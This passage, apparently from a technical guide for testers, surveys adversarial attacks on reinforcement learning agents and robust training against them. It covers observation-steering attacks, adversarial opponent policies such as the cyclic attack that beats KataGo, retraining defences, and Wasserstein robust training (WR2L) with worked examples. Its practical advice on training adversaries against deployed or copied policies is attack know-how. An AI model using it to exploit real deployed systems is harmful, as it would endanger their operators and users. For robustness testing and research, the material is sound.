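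When the observations are images, the adversary has to choose a value for every pixel, which is much harder to learn than choosing 39 numbers. Yamabe and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid, a set of simple mazes, with victims that had learned to perform only moderately well. When the victim observed coordinates in an 8 × 8 maze, the attack raised its average reward from 0.44 to 0.94, close to the target policy's 0.96. When the victim observed colour images, and the attack was limited to changes of at most 3/255 per pixel, the reward rose only from 0.37 to 0.48.

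PA-AD, an attack that uses the victim's gradients, reached 0.92 on the same images, so this victim was easy to steer and only the black-box attack had failed. The white-box attacks on Pong and Space Invaders also worked on images. Testers who have the victim's weights should use them, even if they expect that real attackers won't have them.

Poor tuning can also make the attack fail, because its performance drops sharply if the discriminator and the adversary do not learn at compatible speeds. Yamabe and colleagues considered five learning rates for the adversary and six for the discriminator. Trying every combination would take 30 runs, or about 186 hours, for a single victim and target behaviour.

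### How much contact with the victim the attack needs

Even in the no-box version, the attacker has to alter the victim's observations throughout training and observe what happens next. Yamabe and colleagues report how many hours training took, but not the number of steps.

Training the adversary on a victim in service would be hard to hide, because the untrained adversary would make the victim behave erratically long before learning to steer it. The attack is more realistic for someone who can run the same policy privately, for example by buying the same product and connecting it to a simulator. An attacker could also copy the victim by imitation and train the adversary on the copy. Yamabe and colleagues did not test whether an adversary trained this way would work on the original. The transfer results on CartPole suggest that success would depend heavily on the quality of the copy.

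## Attacking through the behaviour of an opponent

When a victim shares its environment with other agents, an attacker can take control of one of those agents instead of tampering with the victim's observations, rewards or training data. The agent makes only legal moves and the victim sees them accurately, but they lead to situations the victim handles badly. A policy trained to do this is called an adversarial policy.

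In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced this threat model because few real attackers can edit another agent's inputs. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping in front of the car, but can't add noise to the pixels.

### Training an opponent against a frozen victim

The attacker needs a victim whose weights no longer change, which is normal for a deployed policy. As in the Behaviour Imitation Attack, the victim then counts as part of the environment, but the adversary's action is a move that changes the true state instead of a false observation. If the adversary takes action a_α in state s, the next state has probability

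q(s′|s,a_α) = Σ π_v(a_v|s) P(s′|s,a_α,a_v), summed over the victim's actions a_v

where π_v is the victim's policy and P describes how the game responds to both players.

Suppose a runner has to get past a blocker, who is the adversary. If the blocker lies down, the runner swerves 80 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of swerves end in a fall. The blocker therefore wins at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of games by lying down. It can learn to do this by playing, without knowing either number.

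Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries with PPO for 20 million steps. The adversaries received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps through self-play, playing against earlier versions of their opponents. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

### Simulated humanoids and the masking test

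In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stood up, yet it won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. In humanoid sumo, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of its attempts to tackle the adversary. The adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games against two other victims, less than normal opponents did.

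Not all unusual behaviour confused the victims. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, although they won up to half in Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out.

To find out how the adversary was winning, Gleave and colleagues masked the victim's view of its opponent, replacing the opponent's observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. They left both policies unchanged. In You Shall Not Pass, the masked victim, the runner, beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games. The two bodies could still collide, so the adversary must have been winning through what the victim observed rather than by physically getting in the way.

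Masking is useful for diagnosis but is a poor defence. A normal blocker beat the masked runner in 78 per cent of games, up from 47 per cent without masking. An attacker could also train a new adversary to physically obstruct the masked runner.

The attack was much weaker in a version of sumo with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary controls fewer of the victim's inputs, 15 joint positions instead of 24. But four legs are also more stable than two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

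### Predicting the victim's next move

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) gives the adversary a model of the victim. While the adversary trains, a second network, the imitator, learns from the same games to predict the victim's next action. The adversary's policy π_α(a_α|s,ã_v) takes this prediction, ã_v, as an extra input. The imitator only forecasts moves, whereas in policy extraction the attacker uses a copy of the victim to compute perturbations.

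The adversary maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ (r_α − r_v) ]

where r_α and r_v are the two players' rewards. Guo and colleagues had introduced this objective in 2021. It differs from simply maximising r_α only when one player's gain is not exactly the other's loss. If a draw costs each player a point, for example, the difference is zero, so the adversary no longer treats a draw as a defeat.

The imitator learns with GAIL, which works poorly early on because there are few games to learn from. Bui and colleagues therefore also reward it for making the adversary lose. The imitator's reward at each step is log D(s,a_v) − r_α(s), where the discriminator D is close to 1 for actions that look like the victim's. The discriminator's objective, as printed, always has its minimum for each state and action at one end of D's range, so implementations should use the standard GAIL loss for the discriminator instead.

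The table shows the percentage of 1,000 games that each opponent won against the same victims.

| Game | Normal opponent | Win-or-lose reward | Reward difference | Reward difference and imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 | 48 | 80 | 89 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 67 |
| Sumo, humanoids | 7 | 22 | 36 | 72 |
| Sumo, four-legged robots | 39 | 10 | 2 | 3 |

The imitator doubled the win rate in humanoid sumo and helped a little in Kick and Defend, but not in the other two games. With four-legged robots, the adversary hardly ever won but drew 77 per cent of games.

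The win-or-lose column comes from a re-run of Gleave and colleagues' attack, and the re-run looks weak. Their original adversary won 86 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass, more than any attack in the table. They reported the best of five training runs, and the set-ups may differ, since the normal opponent also scored lower in the re-run. A tester should train several adversaries and judge the victim by its results against the most successful one.

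The same problem affects *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which used the language model GPT-4o to design the adversary's reward. In each of four rounds, the model wrote four reward functions, and the results of training on them guided the next round. With further training focused on critical moments, the adversary won 85 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass. Gleave and colleagues' attack won 51 per cent when re-run for this paper, but 86 per cent in the original study. Automating reward design may save a tester work, but these results don't establish that it produces stronger attacks.

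### Beating superhuman Go programs

The humanoid victims were not especially skilled, so their weakness might have disappeared with better training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search, and the amount of search is measured in visits per move. It is superhuman from about 64 visits per move.

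The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary searched ahead, using its own network for its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It trained first against weak early versions of KataGo, then against stronger versions with more search.

The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. A rule against premature passing stopped the attack completely.

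Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it learned the cyclic attack. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then encircles the surrounding stones and captures them. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture.

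More search only partly protected KataGo. Without the passing rule, it lost 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, 82 per cent at a million and 72 per cent at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The strategy transfers better when a person adapts it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games without a computer's help. Keeping a victim policy private therefore offers limited protection if an attacker can practise on a similar public one.

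### Why retraining leaves other weaknesses

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from cyclic positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a version using 32 visits. But after further training against the new versions, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that new adversaries beat later versions of this defence and two others. One of those two alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the architecture caused the vulnerability.

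| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
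| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The cyclic attacks differ mainly in the shapes of the groups. A person who understands one cyclic attack can defend against the others about as easily, but KataGo seems to learn each variant almost separately.

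The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary, which used less than 5 per cent of the victim's training computation, won 81 per cent of games when the victim searched with 512 visits, but hardly any at 4,096. The ninth-round adversary won 42 per cent of games against the same victim even when the victim had 16 times as much search. An attack may fail only because the adversary's training got stuck, so a tester who had trained only the first of these adversaries might have wrongly concluded that enough search makes the victim safe.

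Rock-paper-scissors shows why retraining against one adversary can leave a victim exploitable even when it learns to beat that adversary. A victim that always plays rock loses to an adversary that always plays paper. Retraining teaches the victim to play scissors, and the next adversary plays rock. Only an equal mixture of all three is safe, but a victim trained against a single fixed adversary has no incentive to learn it. In Go, a sound understanding of cyclic groups would defeat the whole family of attacks, but the victim can beat each adversary by learning something narrower.

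Gleave and colleagues also retrained the humanoid runner in You Shall Not Pass against the adversary. The adversary's win rate fell from 87 to around 10 per cent, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Including normal games in the retraining largely prevented this. New adversaries still beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had won before retraining, now by lying where the runners would trip over them.

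Bui and colleagues report more encouraging results. Retraining on a mixture of their adversary and a normal opponent raised the victim's win rate against that adversary from 10 to 91 per cent in Kick and Defend, and from 33 to 88 per cent in You Shall Not Pass. The victims also improved against normal opponents in both games. Victims retrained against the earlier attacks won between 31 and 58 per cent of games against their adversary, so a stronger adversary provides better training. With four-legged robots, however, retraining made no difference to the win rate against the adversary. All the tests used existing adversaries, so they don't show whether a new one would beat the retrained victims.

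According to its training log, KataGo released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and began switching self-play to transformers in August. The log describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient but reports no tests against adversaries. The result for Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer is a reason to run such tests before assuming the weakness has gone.

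### When to test with an adversarial opponent

This test is appropriate when the victim will meet agents that someone else could control, as in traffic, financial markets and games, but not for a robot arm working alone. The attacker does not have to be a direct opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Peng, Zheng and colleagues trained bystanders that take no part in the victim's task. They rewarded the bystanders for damaging or delaying the victim, and used a separate network to estimate this reward from what the bystanders could see. On four StarCraft II maps, the victims' win rates fell from 95–100 per cent to 0–10 per cent.

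In a simulated road intersection, three hostile cars reduced a victim's success rate from 72 to 28 per cent. The drop is hard to interpret because three cars can block even a perfect driver. A low success rate indicates a flaw in the policy only if a competent policy could have done better in the same situation.

Testers can use Gleave and colleagues' controls to find out why a victim loses to an adversary. If random opponents do as much damage as the trained adversary, the victim has a more general problem with unfamiliar behaviour. If masking the adversary in the victim's observations restores its performance, the victim is reacting badly to what it sees. If masking doesn't help, the adversary may be physically obstructing the victim, and the tester should check whether another policy or a human player could get past.

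After retraining the victim, the tester should train new adversaries against it, some starting from the old adversary's weights and others from an earlier checkpoint or from scratch. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack.

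## Training against the worst dynamics within a Wasserstein distance

KataGo and the humanoid runner both learned to beat one adversary and then lost to the next. Wasserstein robust training instead prepares the agent for the worst environment in an ambiguity set, which is a set of environments whose dynamics differ from the simulator's. The set should be large enough to include the real environment, but small enough that some policy still performs well in every environment in it. Defining this set requires a way to measure how far an environment is from the simulator.

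### Measuring the distance between two environments

Suppose a robot pushes a block across a floor. The table gives the probability of each stopping point in the simulator and on two real floors.

| Stopping point | Simulator | Floor A | Floor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.1 m | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5.0 m | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

To turn the simulator's distribution into floor A's, we have to move 0.10 of the probability by 0.1 metres, which costs 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01. For floor B, we have to move the same amount by 4 metres, which costs 0.4. No cheaper way exists in either case, so these costs are the Wasserstein distances. The general definition is

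W_p(P,Q) = ( min E[ d(x,y)^p ] )^(1/p)

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing outcomes x of P with outcomes y of Q, and d is the distance between two outcomes. The example uses p = 1. With p = 2, the cost is the average squared distance, so long moves count for more.

The better-known Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)), is about 0.07 for both floors. It depends only on the probability of each outcome, not on how far apart the outcomes are. But a robot that can cope with a block stopping 10 centimetres too far may not cope with one stopping 4 metres too far.

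A second problem with KL divergence is that it is infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome that is impossible under P. Many physics simulators are deterministic, so each state and action has only one possible next state. If slightly lower friction moves the stopping point from 1.000 to 1.001 metres, the KL divergence is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.001. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) gives the Wasserstein distance's ability to compare distributions with little or no overlap as a main reason for using it in reinforcement learning.

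The choice of d also matters because a robot's state mixes positions, angles and speeds, and changing the units of one changes which environments count as close.

### The robust problem

Let P₀ be the simulator's dynamics. The robust problem is to find the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over P in U of E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

where the ambiguity set U contains all dynamics P with

W( P(·|s,a), P₀(·|s,a) ) ≤ ρ for every state s and action a

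The radius ρ limits how far the worst-case dynamics used in training can be from the simulator's. Suppose a robot can take a short path 0.2 metres from a ledge or a longer one 1.0 metre from it. The reward is 10 for completing the short path, 8 for completing the long one, and 0 for falling. The robot never falls in the simulator, so ordinary training chooses the short path.

An adversary can now change the dynamics within a radius of 0.05 metres, using p = 1. On the short path, it can move a quarter of the probability over the ledge, because 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. On the long path, it can move only a twentieth. The worst-case values are 7.5 for the short path and 7.6 for the long path, so the robust policy takes the long path. At a radius of 0.04, the values are 8.0 and 7.68, so it takes the short path.

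Small problems like this one can be solved exactly, for example through duality. For a robot with continuous states and actions, the problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each state and action.

### WR2L: letting the adversary set the simulator's parameters

*Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Abdullah, Ren and colleagues, 2019) simplified the problem enough to train simulated robots. In its algorithm, WR2L, the adversary chooses the simulator's parameters φ, such as the friction of the ground or the density of the robot's torso, rather than choosing transition probabilities directly. The original simulator has parameters φ₀.

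Abdullah and colleagues also replaced the separate limits for each state and action with a single limit on the average:

D(φ) = E[ W₂²( P_φ(·|s,a), P_φ₀(·|s,a) ) ] ≤ ρ

The average is over the states and actions that occur when an agent acts at random in the original simulator. In a deterministic simulator, D(φ) is the average squared distance between the next states that the two simulators produce. Because ρ now limits a squared distance, a radius of 0.02 allows a root-mean-square shift of about 0.14.

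A limit on the average is much weaker than a separate limit for each pair of states and actions. Suppose there are 100 equally likely pairs, and ρ is 0.02. Separate limits prevent any next state from shifting by more than 0.14, while the average limit allows one next state to shift by 1.41 if the other 99 stay the same.

### The worst-case step

With the policy fixed, the adversary looks for the parameters that lower the expected return most without exceeding the limit. WR2L uses two approximations to make this search solvable.

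The first replaces D with a quadratic function. D(φ₀) is zero, because a simulator is at no distance from itself, and D is never negative. So φ₀ is a minimum, the gradient there is zero, and the first term that remains in the Taylor expansion is

D(φ) ≈ ½ (φ − φ₀)ᵀ H (φ − φ₀)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D at φ₀. A large entry on the diagonal of H means that a small change to that parameter shifts the next states a lot, and so uses up much of the limit.

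The second approximation treats the return as linear in the parameters, with gradient g. Writing δ for φ − φ₀, the adversary's problem becomes

minimise gᵀδ subject to ½ δᵀHδ ≤ ρ

At the solution, g + λHδ = 0 for some positive λ, so δ = −H⁻¹g/λ. Substituting this into the constraint gives the value of λ, and the step is

φ = φ₀ − √( 2ρ / (gᵀH⁻¹g) ) · H⁻¹g

For example, take two parameters with H = diag(2, 8), g = (2, 4) and ρ = 0.02:

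- H⁻¹g = (2/2, 4/8) = (1, 0.5)
- gᵀH⁻¹g = 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 4
- √(2 × 0.02 / 4) = 0.1

The parameters therefore move by (−0.1, −0.05). This meets the constraint exactly, since ½ (2 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.05²) = 0.02.

The return is twice as sensitive to the second parameter as to the first, but the second parameter moves only half as far because changing it reaches the limit sooner. The predicted loss of return is 2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.40. An adversary that followed the gradient, moving the parameters in the ratio 2 to 4, would reach the limit with a predicted loss of 0.34.

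The adversary's step always reaches the limit, however small g is. Dividing g by 1,000 in the example would not change the step. When the return barely depends on the parameters, errors in estimating g can therefore determine the step's direction.

### Estimating the gradient and Hessian from simulator runs

Physics simulators often don't provide derivatives with respect to their parameters, so WR2L estimates g and H from ordinary runs. It adds random noise ξ to the parameters, drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ² in each coordinate, and records the results. If G(φ) is the policy's expected return in the simulator with parameters φ, then

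g ≈ (1/σ²) E[ ξ G(φ + ξ) ]

Suppose there is one parameter and σ = 0.1, and that noise of +0.1 gives a return of 101 while noise of −0.1 gives 99. The estimate is 100 × (0.1 × 101 − 0.1 × 99) / 2 = 10, which is the slope between the two points.

The Hessian uses the same idea but measures distances instead of returns:

H ≈ (1/σ²) E[ ( ξξᵀ/σ² − I ) D(φ₀ + ξ) ]

where I is the identity matrix. To measure D, the tester has to put the original and the altered simulator in the same state, take the same action in both, and compare the next states. H describes the original simulator under random actions, so it doesn't change as the policy improves and needs estimating only once. It does grow quickly with the number of parameters, from 66 distinct entries for 11 parameters to 231 for 21.

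Training alternates between the adversary and the policy:

1. With the policy fixed, estimate g at the current parameters.
2. Compute new parameters with the closed-form step, and repeat from step 1 until the return stops falling.
3. With the parameters fixed, run the policy in this worst-case simulator and update it with PPO.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

PPO itself does not change, so another reinforcement learning algorithm could take its place.

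### The 2019 experiments

Abdullah and colleagues first varied only the pole length in a task where policies balance a pole on a cart. They tested the trained policies with lengths from 0.3 to 3.0. WR2L's policies kept high returns over a wider range of lengths than the standard algorithms did, and that range grew with the radius.

The researchers ran harder tests on two robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Hopper has one leg and hops forward, and HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner. They tested the trained policies on 1,000 versions of each robot, varying 11 parameters for Hopper and 21 for HalfCheetah. On Hopper, WR2L's returns were around 3,000, compared with around 1,000 for PPO.

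Making the agent robust lowered its return somewhat in the original simulator. An agent trained only in that simulator can rely on its exact friction and masses, while WR2L's agent has to use movements that still work when those values change.

The Hopper result was strong for 2019, but it measures performance on a sample of 1,000 systems, whereas WR2L optimises for the worst dynamics within the limit. Nobody searched for the most damaging parameters within that limit. A policy can do well on nearly all of a large sample and still fail in a small region that an adversary would find.

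### Disturbance forces and sampled simulators

Before WR2L, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, which trains robots for unfamiliar dynamics by having a second agent, the adversary, apply forces to them. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, and the two take turns training. The adversary can choose a different force at every step in response to the robot's behaviour, whereas WR2L's adversary picks one set of parameters that stays fixed while the robot acts.

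Pinto and colleagues trained robots against adversarial forces without varying mass or friction, then tested whether the policies could also handle changes in both. On four MuJoCo tasks, policies trained with RARL coped better with a heavier or lighter body than policies trained without an adversary. On Hopper, they also earned higher returns for most combinations of mass and friction. This is plausible because a push and a change in mass both make the body accelerate differently than expected. However, a tester cannot work out from the limit on force which masses the policy can handle.

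*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) used many simulators instead of an adversary. It draws simulator parameters from a chosen distribution, runs the policy with each set, and trains only on the runs with the lowest returns, for example the worst 10 of 100. For Hopper, the distribution covered torso mass, ground friction, foot damping and joint inertia.

EPOpt needs neither gradients with respect to the parameters nor a Hessian. But its random sample can miss a rare bad combination of parameter values, and the chance of this grows with the number of parameters. WR2L searches for bad combinations deliberately, but only locally. Abdullah and colleagues report gains over RARL, but they could not reproduce EPOpt, so their results don't show whether WR2L is better than EPOpt.

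### WR2L in later comparisons

Later comparisons don't settle the question either, because they tend to leave out WR2L. *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares its method with EPOpt and domain randomisation, but not with WR2L. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (Hou, Pang and colleagues, 2020) tests a different Wasserstein method on CartPole, but only against ordinary A2C. The Wasserstein policy kept the pole up longer than the A2C policy when the force on the cart was ten times its normal size, but both failed once the pole's mass exceeded 1.25 (the normal value is 0.1).

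One likely reason for leaving WR2L out is that it is inconvenient to run. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) notes that WR2L and similar methods are limited in practice because they require access to the simulator and control over it.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Task Sequence*. They adopted WR2L's average limit but not its worst-case training, which they consider too cautious and unstable. Their method, DRRL, searches within the limit for simulators that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current policy, and makes them harder as the policy improves. The table shows average returns on robots with changed mass and friction. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, is the baseline without robust training.

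| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1,789 | 4,768 | 2,609 |
| RARL | 1,332 | 3,877 | 2,808 |
| Three RARL-style adversaries | 1,516 | 4,398 | 2,492 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,681 | 4,579 | 2,995 |
| DRRL | 2,190 | 5,061 | 3,414 |

RARL and domain randomisation beat TRPO only on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. On the unmodified Hopper, domain randomisation scored 31 per cent lower than TRPO. These are poor results for established robust methods, although researchers presenting a new method have less incentive to tune the old ones.

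DRRL's lead is also not clear evidence against worst-case training. The DRRL policy sees the previous state and action as well as the current state, so it can infer how slippery the ground is and adjust. In a car-racing test, DRRL did worse without this extra input, though still better than PPO. A fair test of the worst-case objective would give WR2L the same input.

RARL also has mixed results in other studies. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), PPO with domain randomisation performed best overall under most disturbances in a pole-balancing task. RARL performed much like plain PPO, but slightly better against strong pushes on the pole, which it had trained on. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) reports normalised returns on Hopper of 0.79 for RARL and 0.78 for training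 without an adversary when nothing disturbed the robot. Against the worst adversary, RARL scored 0.54 and training without an adversary scored 0.42, while training against a population of adversaries scored 0.70.

The most recent and broadest comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 robust methods under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. It included RARL and domain randomisation but not WR2L. Robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both became much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well. WR2L's focus on dynamics is therefore weak evidence that it would beat other methods when the dynamics change. Its reported advantage still rests on the 2019 experiments.

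### Checking a policy trained with WR2L

Averaging over random actions is a weakness, because a trained robot visits different states from one that acts at random. A hopper that moves at random soon falls over, while a trained one spends most of its time moving fast. Zhu and colleagues describe WR2L as averaging over the states that the current policy visits. This would avoid the problem, but Abdullah and colleagues did not use that average.

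Suppose the adversary controls air resistance, and changing it by c shifts the robot's next speed by c times its current speed. If the robot moves at 0.2 metres per second under random actions, a limit of 0.02 on the squared distance allows c to reach 0.71. At a trained robot's speed of 3 metres per second, the same change shifts the next speed by 2.1, giving a squared distance of 4.5, or 225 times the limit. The limit can also be too strict. If a parameter matters mostly when the robot is on the ground, changing it uses up much of the limit, so the adversary hardly explores it, even if the trained robot would cope badly with a larger change. A tester should therefore measure D again over the states that the trained policy visits.

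The quadratic approximation can also be wrong. The acceleration of a tilting pole is roughly proportional to 1/length. If the original length is 0.5, halving it changes 1/length by 2, but the linear estimate that the approximation squares is only 1, so the real squared distance is four times the approximated one. Doubling the length changes 1/length by 1, but the linear estimate is 2, so the real squared distance is a quarter of the approximated one. WR2L would then train on poles that are shorter than the limit allows and ignore longer ones that it does allow. Once training has produced a worst case, measuring its distance directly takes little compute and can reveal this error.

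The closed-form step can also produce physically meaningless parameters. If the friction coefficient is 0.05 and the formula lowers it by 0.1, the result is negative. Implementations need explicit bounds on each parameter.

WR2L also trains against a single worst case at a time. If a policy fails with both very short and very long poles, it learns nothing about long ones while the adversary uses short ones. Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022) warn in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* that an adversary can get stuck at a local minimum of the return, leaving the policy robust near those parameters and weak elsewhere. Their method keeps several candidate sets of parameters, trains against the worst of them, and replaces any that are too close together or rarely the worst. Jiang and colleagues found that the environments in which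 a policy failed lay further apart as they varied more parameters, so they used the worst 10 per cent of environments instead of a single one. A tester can look for the same problem by restarting the search for bad parameters from many points.

Using the simulator's own parameters also has a drawback, because the adversary can't represent errors that no parameter describes. If the simulator treats a robot's arm as perfectly rigid, no setting will make the arm bend. Abdullah and colleagues tried a more flexible approach, in which the adversary changed the weights of a neural network that represented the dynamics. The agent ended up training against worst cases that were physically impossible, because a small average distance does not make a network's predictions obey the laws of physics. Simulator parameters mostly avoid this problem if they stay within sensible bounds.

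WR2L should not be cited as a method with a proven guarantee. The abstract of the first version, from July 2019, claims a proof that the algorithm converges to a stationary point. The abstract of the fourth version, from September 2019, no longer includes that claim but still describes the solver as "correct and convergent". Even a valid proof would not show that the policy is the best possible under the worst dynamics, because a stationary point is only a place where small changes bring no further improvement. Such a proof would also cover only changes to the dynamics, not deliberate attacks on the agent's observations.

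## Computing the Wasserstein worst case and choosing its radius

WR2L searches for a harmful environment by adjusting a simulator's parameters. Other methods don't need access to these parameters. For each state and action, they use the agent's value estimates to find the next-state distribution within the Wasserstein radius that has the lowest expected value.

### The robust Bellman equation

These methods start from a Bellman equation with a minimum inside it:

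V(s) = max over a of { R(s,a) + γ · min over P in U(s,a) of E_P[V(s′)] }

Here U(s,a) contains every next-state distribution within ρ of the simulator's. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) uses this equation for tasks of fixed length. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly leads to the solution, as with the ordinary Bellman equation, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most 459 rounds.

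The equation lets the adversary choose separately for every state and action, an assumption known as rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that without this assumption, calculating the worst-case return of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The best policy may also have to depend on past states and actions. If the adversary chooses separately for each state but not for each action, and the ambiguity set is convex, a policy that depends only on the current state is enough, although it may have to randomise.

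Rectangularity makes the adversary stronger than most real environments. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing two patches of floor. It brakes on the first patch, where it loses 3 points if friction is low, and pushes a box on the second, where it loses 3 points if friction is high. If the whole floor has the same friction, the worst return is 7. A rectangular adversary can choose low friction on the first patch and high friction on the second, which reduces the return to 4. WR2L avoids this problem because its parameters apply everywhere, but it can't use the robust Bellman equation.

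### Kantorovich duality on three points

The minimum in the equation is a search over distributions, which is an infinite problem when states are continuous. Kantorovich duality turns it into a search for a single number, λ:

min over P with W₁(P,P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { E_P₀[ min over z of ( V(z) + λ d(x,z) ) ] − λρ }

On the right, x is a next state drawn from the simulator. The adversary may move it to any state z, with a penalty of λ per unit of distance. For a Wasserstein distance of order p, d and ρ are raised to the power p. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves the result for almost any movement penalty, value function and central distribution.

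Suppose an action can leave a robot at one of three distances from a ledge:

| Distance from the ledge | Value | Probability in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 m | 6 | 0.3 |
| 3 m | 10 | 0.6 |

The expected value is 7.8. Moving probability to the ledge lowers the expected value by 6 per metre if it starts at 1 m, but by only 3.3 per metre if it starts at 3 m. With ρ = 0.2, the adversary therefore moves a probability of 0.2 from 1 m to the ledge, and the expected value falls to 6.6.

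The dual reaches the same answer by maximising

0.3 · min(6, λ) + 0.6 · min(10, 3λ) − 0.2λ

This is 5.7 at λ = 3, 6.6 at λ = 6 and 6.2 at λ = 8. The best λ is 6, which is the value lost per metre. With ρ = 0.6, the adversary moves all the probability at 1 m to the ledge, and then another 0.1 from 3 m. The worst case is then 5.0, and the best λ drops to 3.3.

If the minimum over z is exact, any choice of λ gives a lower bound on the worst-case value, though a badly tuned λ makes that bound too cautious. An exact minimum is hard to guarantee when V is a neural network. Searching for a harmful environment gives an upper bound, because a worse one may exist, so a tester can use both methods to bound the worst case from both sides.

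### Yang's convex programme

Yang (2017), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, applied duality to the Bellman equation. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (2020) describes the result as a finite convex programme. The key step is to replace each inner minimum with a variable ℓ and a list of constraints. For the three-point example, the programme is:

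maximise 0.1ℓ₀ + 0.3ℓ₁ + 0.6ℓ₃ − λρ subject to ℓₓ ≤ V(z) + λ|x − z| for every x and z

The linear program has four variables and nine constraints, plus λ ≥ 0, and any LP solver can handle it. Yang's own Wasserstein ball contains distributions over the MDP's uncertain parameters rather than over next states, so its radius has different units.

Yang (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control*, extended the method to continuous states. The next state depends on the current state, the action and a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The designer has N recorded samples of the disturbance, and the ball is centred on their distribution. The programme now needs one constraint for each pairing of a sample with a possible disturbance, so 100 samples and a grid of 1,000 possible disturbances give 100,000 constraints at every state. When a worst-case distribution exists,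 there is at least one that moves each sample to a single point, except that it may split one sample between two points. The three-point example with ρ = 0.6 shows the same pattern.

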